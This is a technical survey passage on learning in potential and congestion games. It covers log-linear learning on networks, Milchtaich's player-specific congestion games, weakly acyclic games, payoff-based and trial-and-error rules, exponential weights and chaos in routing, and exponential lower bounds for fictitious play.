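Links can slow the spread of B, but they make all-B more common in the long run. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) prove in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* that, at any fixed β > 0, adding a link raises the share of rounds spent at the profile with the highest potential. In the stag hunt, a new link adds 2 to the potential of all-B and at most 2 to that of any other profile, so the gap between all-B and each other profile never shrinks, and for some profiles it grows.

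If everyone has K neighbours, the share of rounds in which all players choose B is at least (1 + e^(−βK/2))^(−n). The β that guarantees a given share under this formula is proportional to 1/K. Wang and colleagues say the same of the lowest sufficient β, but they prove only an upper bound on it. With 14 players and a target of 90%, the formula gives β = 4.9 on a ring and 0.75 if all are neighbours, while the lowest sufficient values are about 1.30 and 0.19. The ratio between the ring value and the all-neighbours value is nearly the same in both cases, so the proportionality is a good approximation here.

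Much of this effect arises because payoffs are summed over neighbours. A player with more links has more at stake in each choice, so it errs less often at the same β. If payoffs were averaged over neighbours instead, the bound would not depend on K.

The result also doesn't show how long the players take to reach all-B. With 1,000 players who are all neighbours, a 90% share for all-B requires βK, which corresponds to Kreindler and Young's β, to be about 4.6. That is well above their threshold of 3.1, so players who start at all-A would in practice never reach all-B.

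Wang and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of links, it is best to spread them evenly across players when the network is large or β is small. When link weights are adjustable and weight is penalised, *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization* (Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos, 2025) shows that equal weights on all links are optimal, and that the best weight falls as β rises.

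### Simultaneous revision

Detailed balance with exp(βP) requires players to revise one at a time. Suppose two neighbours play the stag hunt with β = 1.

| Share of rounds | Both use A | Mismatch | Both use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player revises per round | 22% | 17% | 61% |
| Both revise in every round | 9% | 43% | 48% |

Each player uses B in 69% of rounds whether the players revise one at a time or both at once. When both revise at once, however, their choices are independent in the long run, because play splits into two separate chains, as it does with simultaneous best replies. Mismatches, which are not equilibria, then become more common than the equilibrium in which both use A.

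As β grows, both players still end up using B most of the time. But if the two neighbours want to be in different camps, all four profiles are equally common at every β, so the players spend half their time in the same camp even though the potential is highest when they differ. In a 2010 study of general revision rules, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Nick Netzer showed that log-linear learning may not select the profile with the highest potential when several players can revise together.

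### Unreliable messages

Players may also misperceive what their neighbours do. In *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks*, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) study neighbours who get the same payoff from matching on either standard and learn each other's choices through messages. Each message is either reversed with probability p or lost with probability q. If players average over many messages before each revision, reversals have the same effect on the long-run distribution as lowering β to β(1 − 2p), and losses have the same effect as lowering it to β(1 − q). For example, reversing one message in ten is equivalent to cutting β by a fifth.

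In the stag hunt, by contrast, reversals make mismatches more common but leave all-B exp(βm) times as likely as all-A. A neighbour who uses A now appears to use B with probability p, which changes the average gain from switching to B from −1 to −1 + 3p. Against a B user, the gain changes from 2 to 2 − 3p. The link potentials become 1 − 3p for two A users and 2 − 3p for two B users, so their difference is still 1.

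If players act on a single message from each neighbour, play still has a unique long-run distribution, but detailed balance generally fails and the distribution has no simple formula. Akyol and Vasconcelos show that the players' choice probabilities are close to those with averaged messages when β is small, and approach those probabilities for any β as the number of messages per revision grows.

### Guarantees after finitely many rounds

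Akyol and Vasconcelos also cite Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), who prove that log-linear learning reaches an approximately efficient equilibrium in finite time in general potential games, even with noisy payoffs or limited feedback. "Efficient" here means having the highest potential. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium with the highest potential is all-B, although all-A gives players higher payoffs.

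No such guarantee can be fast for every large network. If players in the two-camps game with equal weights always came within less than 1 of the highest potential after polynomially many rounds, simulating them would be a fast randomised method for solving Max-Cut, which is NP-hard.

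## Links whose delay differs from user to user

In the traffic games so far, everyone on a road takes the same time. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) lets the delay differ between users. Each of n players chooses one of r parallel links, and player i takes cᵢⱼ(k) minutes on link j if k players use it. These functions may differ between players in any way, as long as no player's delay falls when others join. For example, two companies that rent the same cable may reach it over different local lines. The model also fits animals that choose where to feed. In an experiment that Milchtaich cites, food entered a fish tank from both ends, and six sticklebacks divided themselves between the ends, on average, in proportion to the supply, so no fish could have eaten more by switching.

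### A cycle of best replies

Suppose three users have the following delays in minutes, which satisfy the inequalities in Milchtaich's example.

| | Link A | Link B | Link C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 60 | 15 alone, 20 shared | 10 alone, 25 shared |
| User 2 | 10 alone, 25 shared | 60 | 15 alone, 20 shared |
| User 3 | 15 alone, 20 shared | 10 alone, 25 shared | 60 |

User 1 starts on B, and users 2 and 3 share A. They can then make these best replies:

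1. User 1 moves from B to C and cuts the delay from 15 to 10.
2. User 2 moves from A to C, from 25 to 20.
3. User 3, now alone on A, moves to B, from 15 to 10.
4. User 1 moves from C to B, from 25 to 20.
5. User 2, now alone on C, moves to A, from 15 to 10.
6. User 3 moves from B to A, from 25 to 20, which restores the original profile.

Every move is an improvement, so the game has none of the three kinds of potential. It still has two pure equilibria. In one, each user is alone on the link that takes them 10 minutes, and in the other, each is alone on the link that takes them 15.

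At every profile in the cycle, a second user also wants to move, and that user's best reply leads directly to an equilibrium. For example, instead of step 1, user 2 could move from A to C, after which all three take 15 minutes. If the two users who want to move are equally likely to go first, the chance of completing the cycle once is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64.

Such a cycle needs at least three links. Suppose a cycle used only two, and some user's move brought the second link to its fullest point in the cycle. The first link would then be at its emptiest, and this user would still prefer the second. They would therefore never switch back, so the cycle could not close.

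An endless sequence of best replies also requires at least three users. In such a sequence, somebody's delay must rise at some point. With two users, this happens only when one joins the other's link. If the other then leaves by a best reply, the newcomer has the link to themselves, and neither wants to move again.

### Adding users one at a time

Milchtaich proves that a pure equilibrium exists for any number of users and links. His proof adds users to the network one at a time. Suppose the users already there are at an equilibrium, and a newcomer picks their fastest link. Only that link has gained a user. If someone on it would now prefer another link, they make a best reply, and the link they join then has the extra user. That may cause someone there to move, and so on.

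Each user moves at most once in this chain. When a user joins a link, that link has one more user than in the old equilibrium, and every other link has the same number as before. From then on, the user's link never has more users than it had at that moment and no other link has fewer, so the user's choice remains a best reply. When the chain stops, nobody on the link with the extra user wants to leave. Users on the other links don't want to move either, because their own links are as full as in the old equilibrium and their alternatives are at least as full. The kth entry therefore takes at most k steps, and n users reach an equilibrium in at most n(n + 1)/2 steps.

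A similar argument works if all users are present from the start. At first everyone keeps their link, however slow it is, and then users gain permission to move one at a time. Users without permission only add to the crowding on their links. A user who leaves a link for the first time starts the same chain as a newcomer, but also leaves a gap behind. The gap may attract another user, who then leaves a gap elsewhere. Each user who fills a gap shortens their delay. They never return to a link they left during this chain, because they would face the same, longer delay there. Each user therefore fills at most r − 1 gaps.

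From every starting profile, then, some sequence of at most rn(n + 1)/2 best replies leads to an equilibrium. For 100 users and 10 links, that is at most 50,500 moves. Users eventually follow such a sequence without being told the order, provided that everyone who can gain always has at least some fixed positive probability q of moving next. By Milchtaich's argument, the chance that they do so within any L moves is at least q^L, where L is the length of the sequence. With q = 1/100 and L = 50,500, this lower bound is 10^-101,000, so the argument proves convergence but gives no useful estimate of how long it takes.

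### Unequal loads

Unequal loads do no harm when each driver picks a single road, no road gets faster with load and everyone on a road takes the same time. Player-specific delays do no harm when all loads are equal. Milchtaich shows that the two together can leave a game without a pure equilibrium. In a version of his example with rounder numbers, users 1, 2 and 3 have loads 1, 2 and 3. Link C takes everyone 2x minutes when its total load is x. Each user has one alternative:

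- User 1 can use link B, which always takes them 7 minutes.
- User 2 can also use link B, which takes them 5 minutes alone and 11 with user 1.
- User 3 can use link A, which takes them 9 minutes.

If user 3 is on C, user 1 would take at least 8 minutes there and prefers B. Otherwise, user 1 would take at most 6 minutes on C and prefers it. In the same way, user 2 wants to be on C exactly when user 1 is not, and user 3 wants to be on C exactly when user 2 is not. All three users cannot be satisfied at once. If user 1 is on C, user 2 must be off it and user 3 on it, but then user 1 wants to leave. If user 1 is off C, user 2 must be on it and user 3 off it, but then user 1 wants to join.

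Three users and three links are again the minimum, since weighted games with two users or two links always have a pure equilibrium.

### From potentials to weakly acyclic games

Milchtaich's game is weakly acyclic when loads are equal. The rows below list properties from strongest to weakest. The example in the first row lacks an ordinal potential, and each later example lacks the property in the row above it.

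| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite improvement property | Every improvement path ends | A car and a truck whose driver is indifferent between two roads |
| Finite best-reply property | Every path of best replies ends | Two users with player-specific delays on three links |
| Weakly acyclic under best replies | From every profile, some path of best replies reaches an equilibrium | The three users above |
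| Weakly acyclic | From every profile, some improvement path reaches an equilibrium | Matching pennies with an exit |

In the second example, user 1 takes 10 minutes alone on A, 20 on B, 30 on C, and 40 on A when sharing it with user 2. User 2's delays are the same with A and B exchanged. The users' moves can cycle, but only if they sometimes choose a link other than their best one. User 1 might move from C to B although A is unoccupied and would be faster.

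*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) gives the last example, a version of matching pennies in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 0, and both players also have a third action. When the first player shows heads and the second shows tails, the first player's best reply is tails, but the third action also improves the first player's payoff, from 0 to 1. The second player can then switch to the third action too, which gives both players 3 and is an equilibrium. Players who start with heads or tails and make only best replies never reach this equilibrium, because they never switch to the third action.

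Every weakly acyclic game has a weak potential. Milchtaich's *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* constructs one as minus the number of improvement steps to the nearest equilibrium. At every non-equilibrium profile, at least one improvement step raises this function, although others may lower it. For the three users, it is 0 at the two equilibria and −1 at each profile in the cycle.

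Weak acyclicity also matters for routing on the internet. In another example by Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, three networks can each send traffic to a destination directly or through a neighbour. Each network most prefers to route through a neighbour that in turn uses the third network, and least prefers to route through a neighbour that sends directly. The only equilibrium is for all three to send directly. Suppose networks 1 and 2 send directly and network 3 goes through network 2. If network 3 moves next, it switches to the direct route, which reaches the equilibrium. If network 1 moves next instead, it routes through network 3, and the networks can keep switching routes. They still reach the equilibrium eventually if each always has some chance of moving next.

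There is no fast general test for this property. Mirrokni and Skopalik found that checking it is PSPACE-complete even for games with short descriptions. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira show that a game has the property if every game obtained by removing some of the players' actions has exactly one pure equilibrium. With three or more players, it is not enough for each of these smaller games to have at least one.

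### Why smooth uncoupled rules fail

To make a best reply, users need to know only their own delays and where the others are, so the rule is uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain type leads to equilibrium in all games, even among games with only one equilibrium. Their result makes these assumptions:

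- Players adjust their strategies continuously and smoothly, without random choices.
- Each player's adjustment depends only on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoff function, and not on past play.
- In every game considered, strategies must approach the equilibrium from any starting point, and small disturbances near it must die out at an exponential rate.

The rule can otherwise be anything, and players need not even try to raise their payoffs.

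One of the two proofs uses the same kind of ring as the example with unequal loads. Each of three players chooses left or right. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who differs gets 1 for playing right and aᵢ for playing left, where aᵢ is close to 1. In equilibrium, each player must make the one who wants to differ from them indifferent between left and right. Player 1 must therefore play left with probability a₃/(1 + a₃), which depends on a number that only player 3 knows.

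Suppose all three numbers are 1, so the equilibrium probabilities are 1/2, and a disturbance moves player 1's probability to 0.51. If a₃ were 0.51/0.49 instead, this profile would be the equilibrium and player 1 would have to stay there. Player 1 cannot tell the two games apart, so must also stay at 0.51 in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two players, so nobody corrects their own deviations.

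The matrix that describes how small disturbances evolve has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Disturbances die out exponentially only if all eigenvalues have negative real parts, which would make their sum negative. The equilibrium therefore cannot be stable in the required sense.

This three-player game has no pure equilibrium, so the proof does not rule out learning pure equilibria in finite games that have them. In the other proof, two players choose points in a disk and the only equilibrium is pure. Hart and Mas-Colell also list families of games in which suitable uncoupled rules converge, including two-player potential games. Players who know that they are in such a family can infer something about the other player's payoffs from their own.

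Players can get around the theorem by using random experimentation and memory, as in the two-round rule of Hart and Mas-Colell from the first section. Players who search at random don't need to know which direction to move in, and a player who keeps the same action reveals something about their payoffs without announcing them. But that rule requires players to observe everyone's actions and know their own payoff functions.

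### Learning from experiments

Marden, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, give a rule for players who see only their own actions and payoffs. Each player remembers a baseline action and a baseline payoff, which come from the first round. From then on, each round works as follows:

1. With probability 1 − ε, the player repeats the baseline action. Otherwise the player draws an action at random.
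2. If a different action gives more than the baseline payoff, it becomes the new baseline action, and its payoff becomes the new baseline payoff.
3. If a different action does not give more, the player keeps the old baseline action and payoff.
4. A player who repeated the baseline action replaces the baseline payoff with the payoff just received.

The last step keeps the comparison up to date when others move. Here, a higher payoff means a shorter delay. Suppose user 1 is on B while users 2 and 3 share A. If user 2 tries C, their delay falls from 25 to 15 minutes, so C becomes their new baseline action. User 3, now alone on A, lowers their baseline delay from 20 to 15 minutes. The three users are at an equilibrium after a single experiment.

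It takes at least two experiments to leave an equilibrium for good. Suppose user 1 is on C, user 2 is on A and user 3 is on B, each with a delay of 10 minutes. If user 1 tries B, user 1's delay rises to 20, so user 1 goes back to C. But the experiment also raises user 3's delay to 25, which becomes user 3's baseline. If nobody experiments in the next round, the baseline returns to 10. But if user 3 tries A in that round, user 3 stays on A because its delay of 20 is below the baseline of 25.

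Each step towards an equilibrium thus has a probability of order ε, while leaving one has a probability of at most order ε². Marden and colleagues use this difference to prove that in every weakly acyclic game, for any p below 1, there is an ε small enough that the players are at a pure equilibrium with probability at least p in every sufficiently late round. The theorem does not guarantee that play ever settles, nor does it specify which equilibrium the players reach or how long they need.

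By a rough calculation, with ε = 0.01 the three users need about 300 rounds to get from the cycle to an equilibrium and then stay there for about 15,000. They play a pure equilibrium in about 96% of rounds. In half of the remaining rounds somebody is experimenting, and in the other half they are searching for an equilibrium again. With ε = 0.001, they play a pure equilibrium in about 99.6% of rounds, but the search takes about 3,000 rounds. More players also require a smaller ε. With 100 players and ε = 0.001, somebody draws a random action in almost one round in ten.

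### Trial and error with moods

Young's trial-and-error rule adds moods to the baseline action and payoff, so that players do not react to a single bad round.

- A content player mostly repeats the baseline action and occasionally experiments, keeping a new action only if it pays more than the baseline. If the payoff changes without an experiment, the player becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall.
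- A hopeful player repeats the action. If the payoff is still above the baseline, it becomes the new baseline and the player is content again.
- A watchful player also repeats the action. If the payoff is back at the baseline, the player is content again, but if it is still lower, the player becomes discontent.
- A discontent player tries actions at random. After each try, the player may accept the action and its payoff as the new baseline and become content. This is more likely the higher the payoff.

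In the last example, user 3 would become watchful when user 1 tries B, and would not experiment in the next round. User 1 would have to try B twice in a row to make user 3 discontent, which again has a probability of order ε².

Discontent players may switch to actions that are not improvements, so they can escape cycles that no improvement path leaves. Young's guarantee that players spend most rounds at a pure equilibrium therefore does not require weak acyclicity. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives a related rule that leads to efficient profiles, which need not be equilibria.

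A player could also average the past payoffs of each action and choose using the exponential formula of log-linear learning. Bravo (2011), in *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games*, proves that this converges if players respond weakly enough to payoff differences. Such players keep randomising and reach an equilibrium of a perturbed game instead of the original one.

### Noisy payoffs

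If delays also vary by chance, a single good round may be luck. Marden and colleagues therefore have a second rule, in which players keep their baseline actions for a long phase, experiment occasionally, and compare averages at the end. A player whose average for another action beats the baseline's by a fixed margin switches with some probability less than one, so there is a chance that only one player switches. If the margin and ε are small enough and the phases are long enough, players are again at a pure equilibrium with probability at least p in late rounds. The proof assumes that all players' phases start and end together.

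*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) presents a learning rule without such phases. Each player has a probability for every action and an aspiration level, which is a slowly updated running average of past payoffs. After each round, the player raises the probability of the action just used. The increase is proportional to the payoff if the payoff reaches the aspiration level, and smaller if it falls short. With a small probability λ, the player ignores these probabilities and picks any action at random.

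Chasparis proves that in weakly acyclic games, long-run play concentrates on pure equilibria as the step size, the smallest possible increase and λ all go to zero. All payoffs must be positive, and a player who moves from an equilibrium to a non-equilibrium profile must strictly lose. Players can make their payoffs positive by subtracting delays from a large constant. The condition on noise is more restrictive, because the noise must be bounded and its bound must also shrink to zero in the limit. The averaging used by Marden and colleagues can handle noise of a fixed size.

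The rule can also select a different equilibrium from log-linear learning. In Chasparis's stag hunt, two players who both choose A get 5 each, and two who both choose B get 4 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the one who chose B gets 3. B is risk-dominant, so log-linear learning favours it, but under Chasparis's rule only the equilibrium where all players choose A remains in the limit. In his simulations, the share of rounds spent at that equilibrium approached 100% as the runs got longer.

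### How much players would have to tell each other

None of these guarantees bounds the time to equilibrium by a polynomial in the number of players. In 2010, Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour showed that no uncoupled rule can guarantee such a bound for all games. They counted the bits players must exchange to find an equilibrium when each initially knows only their own payoff function.

A game with n players and two actions each has 2ⁿ action profiles. Each player has a private list of the profiles at which they would not want to switch actions, and a pure equilibrium is a profile that appears on every list. Finding one can require players to exchange about as much information as the lists contain. Hart and Mansour proved that the number of bits players must exchange to find an equilibrium, pure or mixed, grows exponentially with n in the worst case. When players communicate only through their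 actions, each reveals at most one bit per round, so the number of rounds also grows exponentially. The bound holds even for players with perfect memory and unlimited computing power.

Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that players still need exponential communication to find even an ε-approximate equilibrium, for some fixed ε. In *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, they extended the exponential bound to exact equilibria of potential games, including mixed ones. Players who know that a potential exists may therefore still need exponentially long to find an equilibrium. With two players who have N actions each, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least as fast as a fixed power of N. Unlike the PLS and CLS results, these bounds do not depend on any unproved assumption about computation.

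They depend on payoff functions that take exponentially many numbers to describe. Milchtaich's users need far fewer, because each has only rn possible delays. With 100 users and 10 links, they could announce all 100,000 delays and compute an equilibrium by adding users one at a time.

Users who only experiment at random may approach equilibrium very slowly. In *Stochastic Learning Dynamics and Speed of Evolution in Population Games*, Arieli and Young study weakly acyclic games in which the members of large populations switch to better replies at random. If the random influences on different players are independent, the time to come close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the size of the population.

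## Commuters who reweight routes by past delays

A commuter with full feedback learns from a traffic service every evening how long each route would have taken. The commuter can keep a running total of delays for every route and gradually shift towards the routes with the lowest totals, without having to experiment as a player who sees only their own payoffs must.

### Regret and exponential weights

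A commuter's regret after T days is their total delay minus the total delay of the best single route over the same days, given what everyone else did. Suppose a commuter takes the north road on Monday and the south road on Tuesday, for 30 minutes each. The south road would have taken 25 minutes on Monday, and the north road 20 minutes on Tuesday. The best single route was the north road, which would have taken 50 minutes over the two days instead of 60, so the regret is 10 minutes. A learning rule has vanishing regret if the regret per day cannot stay above zero in the long run, whatever the delays.

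Under exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, the commuter takes each route with probability proportional to exp(−η × total past delay), where η is the step size. Equivalently, the commuter multiplies each route's probability by exp(−η × today's delay) every evening, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Log-linear learning uses a similar formula but responds only to the other players' current choices, not to a running total of delays.

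With m routes and delays between 0 and 1, the regret after T days is at most (ln m)/η + ηT. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) restates this standard bound. A fixed step η therefore guarantees only that the regret per day falls to about η. A commuter who knows T in advance can choose η = √(ln m/T), which limits the total regret to 2√(T ln m). With ten routes and 10,000 days, that is about 303, or 0.03 per day.

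### What vanishing regret guarantees

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles in which no player can gain, on average, by switching to one fixed action while the others keep following the distribution. If the distribution is the frequencies of past play, a player's gain from the best such switch is exactly their regret per round. So if every player's regret per round goes to zero, these frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Monnot and Piliouras establish a strong equivalence between no-regret play and this set in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*.

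The set can contain outcomes that are far from any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two commuters have three routes each. Each of the first commuter's routes shares one bottleneck with each of the second's, and a bottleneck delays them only if both use it. The table gives each commuter's delay in minutes.

| | Second on route 1 | Second on route 2 | Second on route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on route 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
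| First on route 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| First on route 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both commuters always have the same delay, so that delay is an exact potential. Suppose both take route 1 on the first day, route 2 on the second and route 3 on the third, then repeat the cycle. Each takes 2 minutes every day, and any fixed route would also have averaged 2 minutes, so neither has any regret after a full cycle. Yet on each day, either commuter could have cut the delay to 1 minute by switching alone. The distribution that gives each of these three profiles probability one third is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the two commuters' choices always match, whereas players in a mixed equilibrium randomise independently.

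Vanishing regret has stronger consequences when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (Chen and Lu, 2016) cites a result that if all such drivers have vanishing regret, traffic is close to an approximate equilibrium on most days. The exceptional days can occur arbitrarily late.

### Many commuters on two identical links

Suppose N commuters choose between links A and B, and the delay on each link equals its number of users. All commuters start with the same probability p of taking A and use exponential weights with the same step size. To leave out chance, they respond to expected delays, so their probabilities remain equal. A commuter expects a delay of 1 + (N − 1)p on A and 1 + (N − 1)(1 − p) on B, so A is slower by (N − 1)(2p − 1).

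The log-odds of A are ln[p/(1 − p)], which is zero at an even split. Each evening, the commuters subtract η times the difference in delay:

new log-odds = log-odds − η(N − 1)(2p − 1).

Near an even split, 2p − 1 is about half the log-odds, so

new log-odds ≈ [1 − η(N − 1)/2] × log-odds.

If the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, the commuters return to an even split, though they overshoot it each time if the factor is negative. If η is larger than 4/(N − 1), the factor is below −1 and each overshoot is bigger than the last. For 101 commuters, this limit on η is 0.04.

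| Probability of taking A | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.01 | 51% | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| η = 0.1 | 51% | 46% | 65% | 8% | 99.7% | 1.8% |

With η = 0.1, the probability eventually alternates between 99.3% and 0.7%. The average delay is then almost 100, compared with 51 at an even split. Always taking the same link would also have averaged 51, so each commuter has a regret of almost 49 per day. This is consistent with the regret bound, which assumes delays between 0 and 1. Here delays go up to 101, so a step of 0.1 is equivalent to a step of about 10 on rescaled delays, and the bound is useless at that step size.

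Any fixed step fails once N exceeds 1 + 4/η. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) prove that exponential weights with a fixed step become unstable in this way at high demand, also with more than two routes and with polynomial delays. They point out that shrinking the step over time is not an easy remedy. If the step on day t is 1/√t, it takes 6.25 million days to become small enough for 10,001 commuters. If the population also keeps growing, the step may never become small enough.

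The problem arises because total demand grows while the links stay the same. If capacity grew in proportion, so that the delay was the load divided by N, the limit would be about 4 for every large population.

### Unequal links and chaos

Chotibut and colleagues mainly study a continuum of commuters whose delay on each of two links is proportional to its load. Let x be the share on the first link and b its share in equilibrium. The update becomes

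new log-odds = log-odds − a(x − b),

where a grows in proportion to both the step size and total demand. The equilibrium is stable as long as ab(1 − b) is below 2. For identical links, b is 1/2 and a is 2ηN, which gives η < 4/N, in line with the limit for N commuters.

If b is exactly 1/2, higher demand produces only the two-day cycle. For every other b, high enough demand produces chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke. There are then cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) had already given an example with delays of x and 10x and a step of 5. In that example a is 55, and the equilibrium is unstable once a reaches about 24.

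The average share of commuters on each link converges to its equilibrium value even when daily traffic is chaotic. Adding up the updates over T days shows that the average of x − b equals the total change in the log-odds divided by −aT, which goes to zero because the log-odds stay within fixed limits. A planner who saw only monthly averages of traffic would conclude that commuters had learned the equilibrium, although average delays can be up to twice as long as at equilibrium.

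### Small steps and pure equilibria

The even split is also unstable when commuters start with slightly different preferences. Suppose the commuters on two identical links have slightly different log-odds that add up to zero. Each commuter then faces slightly more of the others on the link they favour less, and near an even split their log-odds grow by a factor of 1 + η/2 per day, however small the step η is. If two commuters start at 51% and 49% with a step of 0.1, after about 110 days each uses the link they favour 99% of the time, which is almost a pure equilibrium.

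Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, proved that this happens in almost all congestion games with finitely many players. As the step size goes to zero, exponential weights approach a process in continuous time, the replicator dynamics, in which the probability p of each route changes at the rate

p × (the commuter's average delay − the delay on that route).

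Under this process, the expected value of Rosenthal's potential falls at a rate equal to the variance of delay across the routes each commuter might take, summed over all commuters. It stops falling only when, for each commuter, all the routes they use are equally slow.

This can also happen at a mixed equilibrium, but the expected potential is linear in each commuter's own probabilities, so it has no strict minimum where several commuters randomise. Unless it is constant nearby, the commuters can lower it further by changing their probabilities together. Small disturbances therefore push them away from mixed equilibria, except in games with special coincidences such as exact ties.

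In discrete time, the form of the update matters. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares the exponential update with a linear one, in which the commuter multiplies each route's probability by 1 − η × delay, where η is the step size. It proves that the linear update lowers the expected potential every round until the probabilities stop changing. Commuters may use different constant values of η, as long as each is small enough to keep the multiplier positive for every possible delay. If all routes start with a positive probability and the update's fixed points are isolated, the commuters' probabilities converge to an equilibrium, which may be mixed.

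The exponential update has no such guarantee, even for two commuters. In one example by Palaiopanos and colleagues, two identical links have delays equal to half the load, and the step is 10. This is equivalent to a step of 5 when delay equals load, which exceeds the limit of 4 for N = 2. From almost every starting point where both commuters have the same probabilities, they end up alternating between about a 14% and an 86% chance of choosing link A. If the second link is 1.4 times as slow as the first, a large enough step produces chaos.

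Much of the linear update's advantage comes from the limit on its step size. If N commuters face delays equal to load, the longest possible delay is N, so η must be below 1/N. Near an even split, any such step multiplies the log-odds by a factor between 0 and 1, so the commuters never overshoot. With steps this small, the exponential update would also settle at an even split if all commuters started from the same point near it.

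### Fictitious play on a spiral

George Brown proposed an older rule, fictitious play, around 1950. In each round, every player chooses a best reply to how often the others have played each action so far. With two players and full feedback, this means choosing the action that would have earned the highest total payoff over past rounds. Monderer and Shapley proved that in potential games the frequencies of play converge to an equilibrium. This includes games with a weighted potential, because the weights do not change which action is best against any given mixture.

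Commuters' route frequencies can converge even when their travel times remain poor. Suppose two commuters both start on link A, which takes 2 minutes when shared and 1 minute for a lone user. Both switch to B the next day, which leaves the two links' total travel times tied. If both break ties in favour of A, they share a link every day. Their frequencies converge to the mixed equilibrium, but every trip takes 2 minutes, whereas either commuter would have averaged 1.5 by staying on one link while the other kept alternating.

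It can also take extremely long. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, construct games in which both players receive the same payoff and the positive payoffs form a spiral. Their construction gives this game for four actions:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
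| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start in the bottom left corner, where the payoff is 1. If they take turns making best replies to each other's current action, they reach the only pure equilibrium, where the payoff is 7, in six steps. Fictitious play follows the same route, but a player switches only after the new action has made up its earlier shortfall in total payoff. For example, when the players reach the payoff of 3, row 1 has a total of 6 and row 3 has a total of 0. Row 3 now yields 4 per round and row 1 yields 3, so row 3 catches up by only 1 per round, and the row player does not switch for seven rounds.

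| Payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent there | 1 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 141 | 846 |

If players keep their current action when there is a tie, they first play the equilibrium in round 1,026. With six actions each, the spiral has only four more steps, but the players need about 4.7 million rounds to reach the equilibrium. For n actions, Panageas and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of rounds of order 4ⁿ[(n/2 − 2)!]⁴, however the players break ties.

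With many players, the delay can be doubly exponential. Anagnostides and colleagues consider n players with two actions each and a path through their 2ⁿ profiles that changes one player's action at a time. Each profile on the path must differ from all earlier ones, except the one immediately before it, in at least two players' actions. Graph theorists call such a path a snake. For three players, the profiles 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110 form a snake. Every player's payoff is the current profile's position along the snake, or zero if the profile is not on it.

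Fictitious play that starts at the tail cannot skip any position on the snake, because only one switch is ever an improvement. The players spend at least (k − 1)! rounds at position k, and some snakes have a length that is a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the players may therefore need more than 2^(c2ⁿ) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to come within 1/2ⁿ of equilibrium.

### Why stored history delays a switch

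Follow-the-regularised-leader is a family of rules between fictitious play and complete indifference. The player chooses the mixed strategy x that maximises

total past payoff of x − R(x)/η,

where the regulariser R is a penalty that is lowest when all actions are equally likely. If R(x) is the sum of x ln x over the actions, the rule is exponential weights. As η grows, the penalty loses its effect and the rule becomes fictitious play. Unlike fictitious play, these rules have vanishing regret if the step shrinks at a suitable rate.

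Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove that these rules can take at least 2^(cm log m) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to reach an equilibrium in two-player games with m actions each. The bound applies even to reaching an ε-equilibrium where ε shrinks no faster than a power of 1/m. It holds for every regulariser that treats all actions alike, for fixed step sizes and those that shrink like 1/t^α with α below 1, and whether players update together or in turn. The proof uses a version of the spiral with an extra row and column, which steer players who start by randomising evenly to the spiral's outer end.

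Randomising does not help the players find a shortcut, because they rarely choose an action whose total payoff is far behind. Suppose one action gives a payoff of 1 and another gives 0 for a thousand rounds, and then the payoffs swap. Under exponential weights with any fixed step size, the second action needs another thousand rounds to reach a probability of one half. On the spiral, each wait leaves the actions that the players will need later with a larger deficit, so the next wait is longer.

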